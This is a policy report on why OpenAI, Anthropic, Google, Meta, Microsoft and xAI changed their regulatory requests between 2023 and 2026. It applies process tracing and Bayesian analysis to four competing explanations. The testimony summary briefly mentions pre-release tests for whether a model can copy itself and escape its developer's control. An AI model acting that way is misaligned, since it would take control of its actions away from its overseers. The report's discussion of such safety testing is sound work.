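# Why frontier AI companies changed their policy positions after 2024: four explanations and the evidence for each

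## What the companies asked for before and after 2024

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six of them matter most to American policy: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and builds its own models; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. All six try to influence the rules they will have to follow. Their executives testify to legislatures and publish essays, and their policy staff answer government consultations and lobby officials.

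Between 2023 and 2026, some of these companies reversed their policy requests twice. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Senate for rules that could keep a dangerous model off the market. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the federal government to shield them from state AI laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a government approval process would be "disastrous". By September 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules. Over the same period, Donald Trump returned to the White House promising to remove barriers to American AI, OpenAI grew from a research laboratory into a large business that needed capital, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Each of these changes has been offered as the explanation for the reversals.

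### The requests of 2023

Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman 2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model, as a drug maker must before selling a drug, whereas registration would only require the company to tell the government what it is doing.

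At the hearing, Altman dropped the milder option. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three reforms they would impose if they were in charge. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by independent experts to check whether models met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether such tools should need a licence, Altman answered, "We've been calling for this."

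Later accounts of Altman's request for licensing tend to omit a condition he attached. When Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, Altman replied that he meant one for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (loosely, a system that works at human level across many fields), not for the models of that day. He added that getting there might take a long time. The scheme he was asking for would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023.

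The hearing also put pressure on witnesses to agree. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants and asked leading questions. But company witnesses could still disagree, as Christina Montgomery of IBM did when she told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary. He responded only with disbelief.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) proposed that new models "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven companies had just made voluntary testing commitments at the White House, and Amodei said legislation could go further by making the tests compulsory and barring the release of models that failed. His main reason was the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found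 that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating the trend, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He did not ask for a licensing agency, and he admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy. But requiring a model to pass tests before release has much the same effect as requiring a licence, as long as someone other than the developer decides what counts as passing. Unlike Altman, he also said that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

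Rivalry with other countries was already part of the case. Amodei wanted the United States to secure its supply of chips and chip-making machines, partly because a protected lead over them would give it room to impose strict standards on its own companies.

### The requests of 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House call for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". The call drew more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. OpenAI's first request was for preemption, which means federal law overriding state law, and Google asked for it too. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a national standard or by passing a moratorium, which stops states from regulating for a time.

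Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He proposed that companies work with a federal office under the Commerce Department, on a "purely voluntary" basis, to test models and share what they learned about risks. In return, they would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such rules, he cited California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant this protection. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the proposed framework would give companies access to the federal government without setting any rules.

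Asking for preemption does not by itself contradict the 2023 testimony. A company can sincerely want one federal regulator and no state ones, and the licensing agency Altman proposed was federal. But the federal oversight OpenAI offered to accept had weakened, from an agency that could put it out of business in 2023 to an office with which it would cooperate voluntarily in 2025.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union into "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and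 that if American rules cut off any of these, people will use a better product from somewhere else. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed and also warned against pre-approval requirements at state level. When asked about a much lighter proposal, to have NIST set standards, Altman said he did not think it was needed, though it could be helpful.

Altman's exchange with Cruz is hard to read as anything but a reversal, because approval before release was the core of what he had proposed to Kennedy. Cruz's question was as loaded as Graham's had been, though, and hardly any witness would defend heavy-handed regulation. Altman also did not reject all regulation. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense to him, and when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no.

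The condition he gave Hirono makes his positions even harder to reconcile. In 2023 he proposed the licence for systems near AGI, which were possibly far in the future. In his prepared statement for the new hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. On that forecast, the systems he had wanted licensed were less than four years away, yet he no longer asked for a licence.

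Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, observed that safety came up dozens of times in the first testimony and was notably absent from the second. This slightly overstates the change, because the second testimony's written statement has a short passage saying that AGI must be safe to reach its potential and that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly. But the statement requests no safety rule. It says the country needs more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers.

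Anthropic took a different position that year. It lobbied against federal preemption, and Amodei argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute compiled the leading developers' public positions up to mid-2025, largely from press reports and the companies' own letters. A transparency law makes developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but gives no one the power to block a release. Anthropic's position had therefore shifted somewhat, since defending states' right to require disclosure is a smaller request than asking for tests that models must pass by law.

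### The requests of 2026

In June 2026 Altman was still urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). But the policy agenda OpenAI published that same week put the safety, security and accountability of frontier models at the top of its priorities (OpenAI, 2026).

Three months later OpenAI asked for more. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now wanted mandatory regulation tied to what a model can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Euronews called this a U-turn in its headline, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has also endorsed a measure that would make outside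 audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A law can require a company to run an evaluation before release without letting an agency make the final decision, so such a gate is not necessarily a licence. But compulsory tests before release and independent audits are two of the three things Altman had asked Kennedy for in 2023.

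Within days, Altman was promising to slow down without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown that September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

### The six companies side by side

The table below sets out the main requests. A dash leaves a position open.

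| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May: licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits | March: relief from state laws. May: prior approval "disastrous" | September: mandatory national rules with evaluation gates | Far, in both directions |
| Anthropic | July: compulsory tests that a model must pass before release | Against preemption; for state transparency and safety standards | September: Amodei calls for a slowdown | Little; a milder request in 2025 |
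| Google | 2022–23: keep general-purpose models out of the EU's "high-risk" class | March: preemption of state laws | September: Hassabis backs the slowdown | Little before 2026 |
| Meta | 2022–23: lighter EU duties, with exemptions for open-source models | Preemption of state laws | — | None up to 2025 |
| Microsoft | EU: lighter duties on general-purpose models. US, May: licences for the most capable models | May: warns against pre-approval | — | Far, by 2025 |
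| xAI | Musk personally in favour of regulation | No known position on preemption | September: Musk backs the slowdown | Little, on thin evidence |

Only OpenAI and Microsoft clearly reversed their positions in 2025. Microsoft had published its own proposal for licensing highly capable models, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, in May 2023. Its reversal is easy to overlook because Smith spent only a couple of sentences on pre-approval at the 2025 hearing. The entry for xAI is based almost entirely on Musk, who wrote in a 2024 post supporting SB 1047 that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

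Meta came closest to never favouring binding rules on developers, and between 2023 and 2025 Google was not far behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google argued in Brussels that regulation should instead apply to the businesses that put a model to some risky use. Companies with that view had much less to reverse in 2025, so the common account that the AI industry asked for regulation and then turned against it is true of only some companies.

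### Lobbying in Brussels before the testimony

Even for OpenAI, 2023 may be a misleading baseline. That June, Perrigo published documents about the EU's AI Act in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Time magazine had obtained them from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on systems it classes as "high risk". OpenAI did not want its general-purpose models in that class.

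Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 to raise concerns about the EU's draft AI Act. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk for generating text or images that could pass as human work, and it asked for exceptions for some uses in education and employment. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave developers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, read the white paper as a plea to let the company regulate itself. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the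 law and its own public statements had since changed.

The dates somewhat weaken the charge of double-dealing. Most of the documents come from 2022, before ChatGPT existed and at least eight months before Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. The one 2023 meeting that Perrigo describes was a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features. Altman also objected to the European law publicly. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he soon withdrew.

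The two positions can also be consistent. The European rules would have burdened products OpenAI was already selling, while the licence Altman described was for systems nobody had yet built. Someone who thought current models were fairly harmless and future ones dangerous would want that combination, but so would a company that preferred to be regulated later. The documents don't show which reason applied, but they do show that OpenAI resisted costly, near-term rules before the second Trump administration. Part of the apparent shift in 2025 is that OpenAI was voicing this resistance in Washington as well as in Brussels. That doesn't explain the whole shift, because the European papers don't discuss approval for the most capable models, and Altman took opposite public positions on that two years apart.

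### Four explanations

The explanations on offer are not exclusive. Several could be true of one company at once, and what explains OpenAI need not explain Microsoft.

The belief explanation is that the companies changed their minds. A change of *risk belief* means that they came to think AI less dangerous than before. The closest statement of this is Altman's claim in 2025 that the good from AGI would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". This is weak evidence of a change, because in 2023 he had already said that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed the risks, and in 2025 he still expected AGI to create new risks. A change of *feasibility belief* means that a company thinks AI about as dangerous as before but has lost confidence that governments can write rules that work, or that good rules can pass. Altman himself gave this reason when he told Schatz that "as I've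 learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far.

The commercial explanation is that the companies changed their requests because they needed revenue, investors and computing power. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, told Perrigo that OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to mask a financial interest in weaker rules. She was speaking of the 2022 white paper, so on her account OpenAI already had that interest then. Goldman instead describes a company that had changed. By the summer of 2024, half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. By May 2025, nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales, and Altman was defending a corporate restructuring as the way to raise the capital it needed.

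According to the accommodation explanation, companies told a Democratic administration worried about safety that they wanted rules, and told a deregulating Republican one that they did not, to win favour or avoid punishment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, similarly argues that the industry's "superficial consensus on guardrails" fell away as the centre of power shifted towards deregulation. The tone of OpenAI's March 2025 submission is consistent with this explanation, since it opens by quoting one of Trump's executive orders and soon declares agreement with his administration. But the tone is weak evidence, because people who want something from a government usually write to it that way.

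Finally, the China-race explanation accepts the companies' stated reason, that rules slowing American developers would let Chinese ones overtake them. Lehane argues that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law handicaps only one side, and that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In the same letter, he also cites China to support freer use of copyrighted material for training and looser limits on chip sales to friendly countries. Meyer took this repetition as a sign that OpenAI was using China to justify things it wanted anyway. OpenAI could equally have cited China so often because it believed the race was close and affected every part of its business.

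## What each explanation predicts

OpenAI's repeated references to China fit two opposite accounts of its motives. Most of what companies tell governments is similarly weak evidence of motive, because lobbyists choose arguments for their effect on the listener and may or may not believe them. Political scientists faced the same problem earlier, when they debated whether American employers had wanted the welfare state.

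### What companies want and what they ask for

Business groups have often endorsed a new social programme shortly before it became law. Peter Swenson, a political scientist, took this as a sign that employers' interests drive such programmes. Large firms that paid for their own pension schemes, for example, could gain by handing the cost to the state, because their smaller competitors did not pay for pensions.

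Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, interpret the same endorsements differently. People in politics anticipate how others will react, so they tend to ask for the best result they think they can get, which may be far from what they want. A company's support for a law can therefore express a real preference or only "reluctant acquiescence in light of a weak political position". Hacker and Pierson cite the Social Security Act of 1935, which created compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance. By then the Depression had reduced employers' allies in Congress to a small minority. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on an advisory council for the law, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. Many of the few who backed the Act did so because they feared the alternative would be worse.

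Support of this kind shows only how a company ranks the options it thinks are still open. An employer who backs the milder of two insurance bills may still prefer no bill. Altman's 2023 request for licences is ambiguous in the same way. He may have wanted them, or he may have expected Congress to pass something and asked for the version that would burden OpenAI least at the time.

*The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) seeks to distinguish real support from tactical support using the passage of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. In January 1964, Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". In May 1965, after the Democrats had won the November 1964 election by a landslide, he testified that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital care, and he argued for larger cash benefits.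 Later in November 1964, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) told business leaders that it could rely on only two members of the key House committee to oppose Medicare, and it urged them to back a narrower Republican plan. But NAM's members had not changed their minds. When it polled them in January 1965, they almost unanimously opposed Medicare in any form.

Even private letters from this period can mislead. In February 1965 a NAM official wrote to John Byrnes, the Republican behind the narrower plan, that industry could strongly support five of its features. Swenson took the letter as evidence that business interests had shifted. Broockman notes that on all five points the official compared the plan with the administration's bill, not with having no programme. He argues that industry could prefer the plan to that bill without wanting either.

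Broockman's remedy is to compare what people ask for as their circumstances change, over time and between audiences. Wilbur Mills, the House committee chairman who shaped the final Medicare bill, spoke readily about it to older constituents but avoided it in front of local chambers of commerce, even after it had passed and he was claiming credit for other laws. For changes over time, the most useful evidence came from before the election, because scholars on both sides of the dispute expected business groups to sound favourable once Medicare was sure to pass and disagreed only about what the groups had wanted until then. Similarly, what AI companies asked for before November 2024 can distinguish between the four explanations better than most of what they later wrote to the Trump administration.

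In the Medicare case, however, Broockman could treat the election as the only plausible cause of the shift because the economy did not change suddenly between 1964 and 1965. He contrasts this with the Depression, which may have changed what businesses wanted at the same time as their power to get it. The AI companies' situation in early 2025 looks more like the Depression, because a new administration, a strong Chinese model and a growing need for capital all came at about the same time. A change of position after the election therefore does not by itself show that the election caused it.

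A change of position also doesn't reveal which position was sincere. Broockman could settle that for Medicare because he had the lobby's internal records. He lists several reasons why people misstate their preferences, and two of them lead to different conclusions about which of the AI companies' statements were tactical. People overstate their support for a law when they expect some version of it to pass, which would make the 2023 testimony tactical. They also trade support for access, much as business donors give more money to whichever party controls Congress, which would make the 2025 submissions tactical. Hacker and Pierson suggest using theory to work out a company's interests in advance. Broockman replies that this is nearly impossible in practice, and the commercial interests of AI companies support his view.

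### Self-restraint and commercial interest

A company can also try to head off a law by behaving as though it already existed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which consumers who want regulation have to bear the cost of entering politics to get it. If firms restrain themselves enough beforehand, consumers have less to gain and may not bother. The model fits American data on toxic chemicals. Firms released less where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, grew.

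A company that made voluntary safety commitments in 2023 to forestall a law loses that reason to keep them once a law looks unlikely, so we would expect it to let them slip. If it made them because it feared its own technology, we would expect it to keep them.

In 2025, federal rules became less likely, but the states were considering hundreds of AI bills, so the threat of regulation had mostly shifted to the states. The model therefore predicts that companies would keep offering voluntary measures wherever these might help them avoid state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed voluntary federal testing in return for relief from state rules, which fits this prediction well. The proposal is also consistent with a sincere belief that one federal office would test models better than fifty states.

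Commercial interest can even lead a company to ask for regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) list the selfish motives that economists have proposed for voluntary pollution cuts, including both deterring stricter standards and encouraging stricter standards that "raise rivals' costs". A large AI developer could have wanted licences in 2023 because small competitors would struggle to get them, and opposed an approval requirement in 2025 because it would delay the developer's own releases. If the commercial explanation is only that money mattered, it fits any request a company might make. A testable version has to specify the cost or gain that changed, such as a new product that a rule would delay or an investor who needed reassurance.

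### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case by going through its events in order and looking for clues that fit one explanation better than the others. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts clues by what they can prove and illustrates the categories with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer, John Straker.

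An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing does not confirm it. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, carried a possible weapon, so he remains a suspect, as would anyone else with a weapon. He fails a second hoop test because someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry.

An explanation that passes a *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, gains strong support, but one that fails may still be true, just as a murderer may no longer be holding the gun when the police arrive. The curry is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in Straker's house. Most clues are too weak for either test and only slightly change the odds. Collier calls these *straws in the wind*, and several together can make a good case. In social science, a single clue rarely confirms one explanation and eliminates all the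 rest, though a combination of clues may.

One hoop test for the accommodation explanation is whether the company changed its request after power changed hands, or once a change looked likely. If a company was already fighting safety rules while the Biden administration favoured them, it can't have started fighting them to please the administration in power. A smoking gun would be an internal message in which executives drop a request because the White House disliked it. The NAM's discussion of November 1964 comes close. Broockman warns that such explicit statements are rare in the historical record, so their absence is only weak evidence against the explanation.

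The strength of a clue also depends on what the investigator already assumes. Straker had a surgical knife on him when he died. If it would be extraordinary for a horse trainer to carry one, the knife proves that he meant to harm the horse, but if it would be merely odd, the knife only raises the suspicion. Similarly, Altman told Senator Schatz that he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far. His remark is strong evidence of a changed belief to someone who thinks executives tell committees what they really think, but weak evidence to someone who thinks testimony is mostly tactics.

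### Predictions for six observations

All four explanations can account for a company asking for fewer rules in 2025, so the change alone does not help to choose between them, though its details might. Wang (2026) argues that different causes can produce the same general type of outcome but typically leave different features in it, which an investigator can compare with what each hypothesis predicts. For the AI companies, the relevant details include when they changed position, what they said in private and to whom.

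| Observation | Belief | Commercial | Accommodation | China race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Change follows new evidence about risk, or failed attempts to write rules | Change follows funding needs, new products or bills that would cost money | Change follows a shift in who holds power, or the clear prospect of one | Change follows news of Chinese progress |
| Private reasons | Same doubts as in public | Costs, liability, investors | What officials want and how they might retaliate | Estimates of the American lead and of how far rules would shrink it |
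| Differences between companies | Follow leaders' views of risk, even where finances are similar | Follow business models and need for capital | Follow dependence on federal contracts, permits and goodwill | Small, since all face the same Chinese rivals |
| Differences between audiences | Small, apart from doubts about particular governments | Resistance wherever a rule is costly | Requests match what each audience wants to hear | Resistance to rules that bind only one side; more openness to rules that also bind China |
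| Chip-export positions | No clear prediction | Follow sales: sellers want looser limits, developers may want rivals kept short of chips | Follow the administration, even when it loosens limits | Support for strict limits, even when the administration loosens them |
| Conduct when the administration objects | Company holds its position and bears the cost | Company yields if federal favour is worth more than the point at issue | Company yields | Company holds out where yielding would help China |

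These predictions are tendencies, and the table simplifies some of them. A company acting on beliefs about feasibility may sincerely support a rule in Washington and oppose the same rule in Sacramento because it trusts one regulator more than the other. Someone who accepts the China argument may favour selling chips abroad because they think foreign customers would otherwise buy Chinese ones. The explanation would then fit almost any export position, so this version of the argument needs independent support before it can be used to defend it.

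An observation helps distinguish between the explanations when it is much more likely under one than under the others. Timing helps little for early 2025, because the possible causes happened close together, but it is more useful for anything that happened before the election. A company's position on chip exports is the best test of the China argument, since a company that fears Chinese developers should not want them to have more computing power. The best test of accommodation is whether a company tells different audiences different things about the same rule. OpenAI's statements in Brussels and Washington are only a partial test, because they concerned different systems.

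The last observation in the table counts for more than the others because a company that keeps asking for a rule after the government has threatened it loses money, freedom or favour by doing so, whereas any company can claim principles in a letter. Such behaviour rules out simple accommodation, but it does not quite establish belief, because a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. Anthropic, for example, may have opposed preemption in 2025 out of conviction, but it also sells its models partly on their safety. Conviction becomes the better explanation only when the loss is larger than any plausible gain in reputation.

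### A worked example

Putting numbers on such judgements makes them easier to check. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see Bayesian probability as a possible bridge between qualitative and quantitative research. The method starts with a probability for each explanation before the evidence comes in, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives the updated probabilities, which add up to 100%. In symbols, for explanation H and evidence E:

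P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ the sum of P(H′) × P(E | H′) over every explanation H′

Suppose a company opposed a state safety bill, such as California's SB 1047, before the November 2024 election. Suppose also that one of the four explanations gives the main reason for its policy positions, and that each starts with a probability of 25%. The likelihoods of opposition under each explanation are illustrative guesses. The commercial explanation gets 0.6, because the bill would bring costs and legal liability. The belief explanation gets 0.5, because a company that doubted the risk or the merits of the rule would oppose the bill, but one that still feared the risk might not. The China-race explanation gets 0.4, because concern about Chinese competition was a reason to oppose the bill, though a less pressing one than after DeepSeek released R1. Accommodation gets 0.1, because the administration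 then in power was worried about safety, so opposing a safety bill was unlikely to please it.

| Main driver | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 31% |
| Commercial | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 38% |
| Accommodation | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 6% |
| China race | 25% | 0.4 | 0.100 | 25% |

The evidence lowers the probability of accommodation from 25% to 6% but barely distinguishes among the other three explanations, which remain close together. The probability of the China-race explanation does not change, because its likelihood of 0.4 equals the average of the four.

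A defender of the accommodation explanation might argue that companies try to please any powerful official, not just the president. Opposition to the bill would then be less surprising, because a governor might dislike the bill or a company might expect the other party to win in November. Its likelihood under accommodation might rise to 0.4. The probabilities would become 26% for belief, 32% for commercial pressure, 21% for accommodation and 21% for the China race. The broader definition raises accommodation from 6% to 21% without any new evidence.

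If the company had not opposed the bill, accommodation would have gained less support under the broad definition than under the narrow one. The likelihood of that outcome is one minus the likelihood of opposition, so it is 0.9 under the narrow definition and 0.6 under the broad one. The probability of accommodation would have risen from 25% to 38% under the narrow definition, but only to 29% under the broad one. A loosely defined explanation is hard to refute, and for the same reason it gains little from favorable evidence. If accommodation includes pleasing any official who might matter, almost any position fits it, and the explanation no longer predicts anything.

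The definition of accommodation can affect the result as much as the starting probability does. Someone who starts by giving accommodation a 50% probability, and splits the rest equally among the other explanations, ends at 17% under the narrow definition and 44% under the broad one. An analyst should therefore fix the definition before looking at the evidence. This report keeps the narrow definition, which covers only accommodation of the administration in power. Courting a likely future president would be a separate explanation, with its own starting probability and predictions.

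A clue also supports an explanation only in comparison with a named rival, as Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) stress in *Understanding Bayesianism*. Opposition to the bill favours belief over accommodation by five to one on the narrow definition, but it favours commercial pressure over belief, though only by six to five. Someone who compared belief only with accommodation would be far too confident in the belief explanation.

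### Causes that overlap

The example assumes that exactly one of the four is the main cause. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. The paper proposes a typology of the other ways explanations can relate, such as working together to produce an outcome or one extending another. Collier endorsed the typology in a 2019 addendum to his article.

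Bennett and colleagues think that careful wording solves most of the problem. Their example is whether greed or grievance causes rebellions. "Greed matters" and "grievance matters" can both be true, and both are too vague to test because neither specifies how much the cause matters or how it works. "Greed is the primary factor", however, excludes "grievance is the primary factor". An analyst can then add rival hypotheses that combine the two causes. In one of their examples, greed and grievance independently make rebellion more likely. In another, greedy leaders can start a rebellion only where their followers already have grievances. Bennett and colleagues advise testing the simple hypotheses first, because a complicated one can fit almost any evidence and should be penalized for that.

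The four explanations can be compared this way, but a company's shift may not have one main cause. A plausible combined explanation for OpenAI is that its need for capital and computing power made federal goodwill valuable, and that it changed its policy requests once an administration hostile to regulation could grant or withhold that goodwill. On this account, neither factor would have been enough alone, so neither can be called the main cause. The combined explanation predicts the largest shifts in companies that both need outside money and depend on federal decisions, and smaller shifts in companies with only one of these traits.

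The causes can also produce one another. Commercial pressure may change what an executive sincerely believes about the risks, because people more easily believe what is in their financial interest. A company's outlook can also change without anyone changing their mind if the worried employees leave, as many of OpenAI's long-term-risk staff did. Chinese progress can weaken the belief that American rules would work, because a dangerous model might then come from a developer those rules do not reach. And a company that wants to please an administration preoccupied with China has good reason to talk about China, so the China argument can itself be a way of accommodating the administration.

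Laws can change what companies want. Hacker and Pierson describe how employers in Wisconsin mostly opposed the state's unemployment insurance bill, but became keen supporters after a mild version passed and neighbouring states considered costlier plans. An AI company that has already adapted to one state's transparency law could come to prefer a national version without changing its view of the danger.

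The order of events can sometimes distinguish these causal chains. If the need for capital changed what executives believed, they should have needed capital before they began to doubt regulation, and they should express those doubts in private as well as in public. If executives kept their old beliefs and changed only their policy requests, their private statements should still resemble what they said in 2023.

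## Which changes came before the 2024 election

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. Changes that companies made before the election can't have been responses to his administration, though a company might have moved early because it expected him to win. Before the election, OpenAI had already relaxed its rule on military use, and most of the frontier companies had taken sides on a California bill that would have required safety tests.

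### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI published a version that still forbade customers to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* gives the same date for the rewrite and mentions only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services.

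When journalists asked, the company gave a fuller reason, saying it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, the company said it was unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy ruled out such work.

This was a change in what OpenAI would sell, so it is only indirect evidence about what the company wanted from lawmakers. But it does show that OpenAI dropped a restriction on sales to a large customer while Joe Biden was president. In November 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had called AI a key part of the Pentagon's approach to innovation, though she thought most available tools were too immature to meet its ethical principles. Commercial pressure and accommodation both explain the change well, but OpenAI would have been accommodating an administration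 that worried about AI's risks and still wanted AI for defence.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to large modifications of such models. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

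Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. It would have had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

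Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

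SB 1047 was stricter than a transparency law but did not create a licence. Developers would have decided whether to release a model without an agency's approval, and could have been taken to court over that decision. The bill also included the pre-release tests and independent audits that Altman had proposed in 2023, though he proposed them for systems approaching AGI, while the bill covered models above a threshold of computing power and cost.

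### What the companies told California

OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for the same few specialists. Kwon also warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over "countries like China". He was content to let states handle issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

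Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is close to right, because Kwon objected mainly to who would enforce the safety protocols rather than what they had to contain. If that were OpenAI's only objection, it should have wanted similar duties in federal law. But Kwon said OpenAI supported three bills in Congress that, as he described them, would have placed no obligations on developers. They would have given the US AI Safety Institute (a testing body within NIST) a firmer legal basis, widened access to research computing, and funded AI education.

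Eight days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to let the institute test new models before release. Altman wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which GZERO Media (2024) took as a further rebuke to California. Brian Albrecht, an economist quoted in the same article, called the agreements "a very standard response to expected regulation". The economic model of self-regulation also predicts such agreements when a costly law is close to passing, and the legislature had passed SB 1047 that same week.

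Meta had written to Wiener in June. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta released its Llama models as open source, letting anyone download and modify them, and it feared liability for what other people did with them. The objection concerned Meta's own business, and the company had asked the EU for open-source exemptions at least a year earlier.

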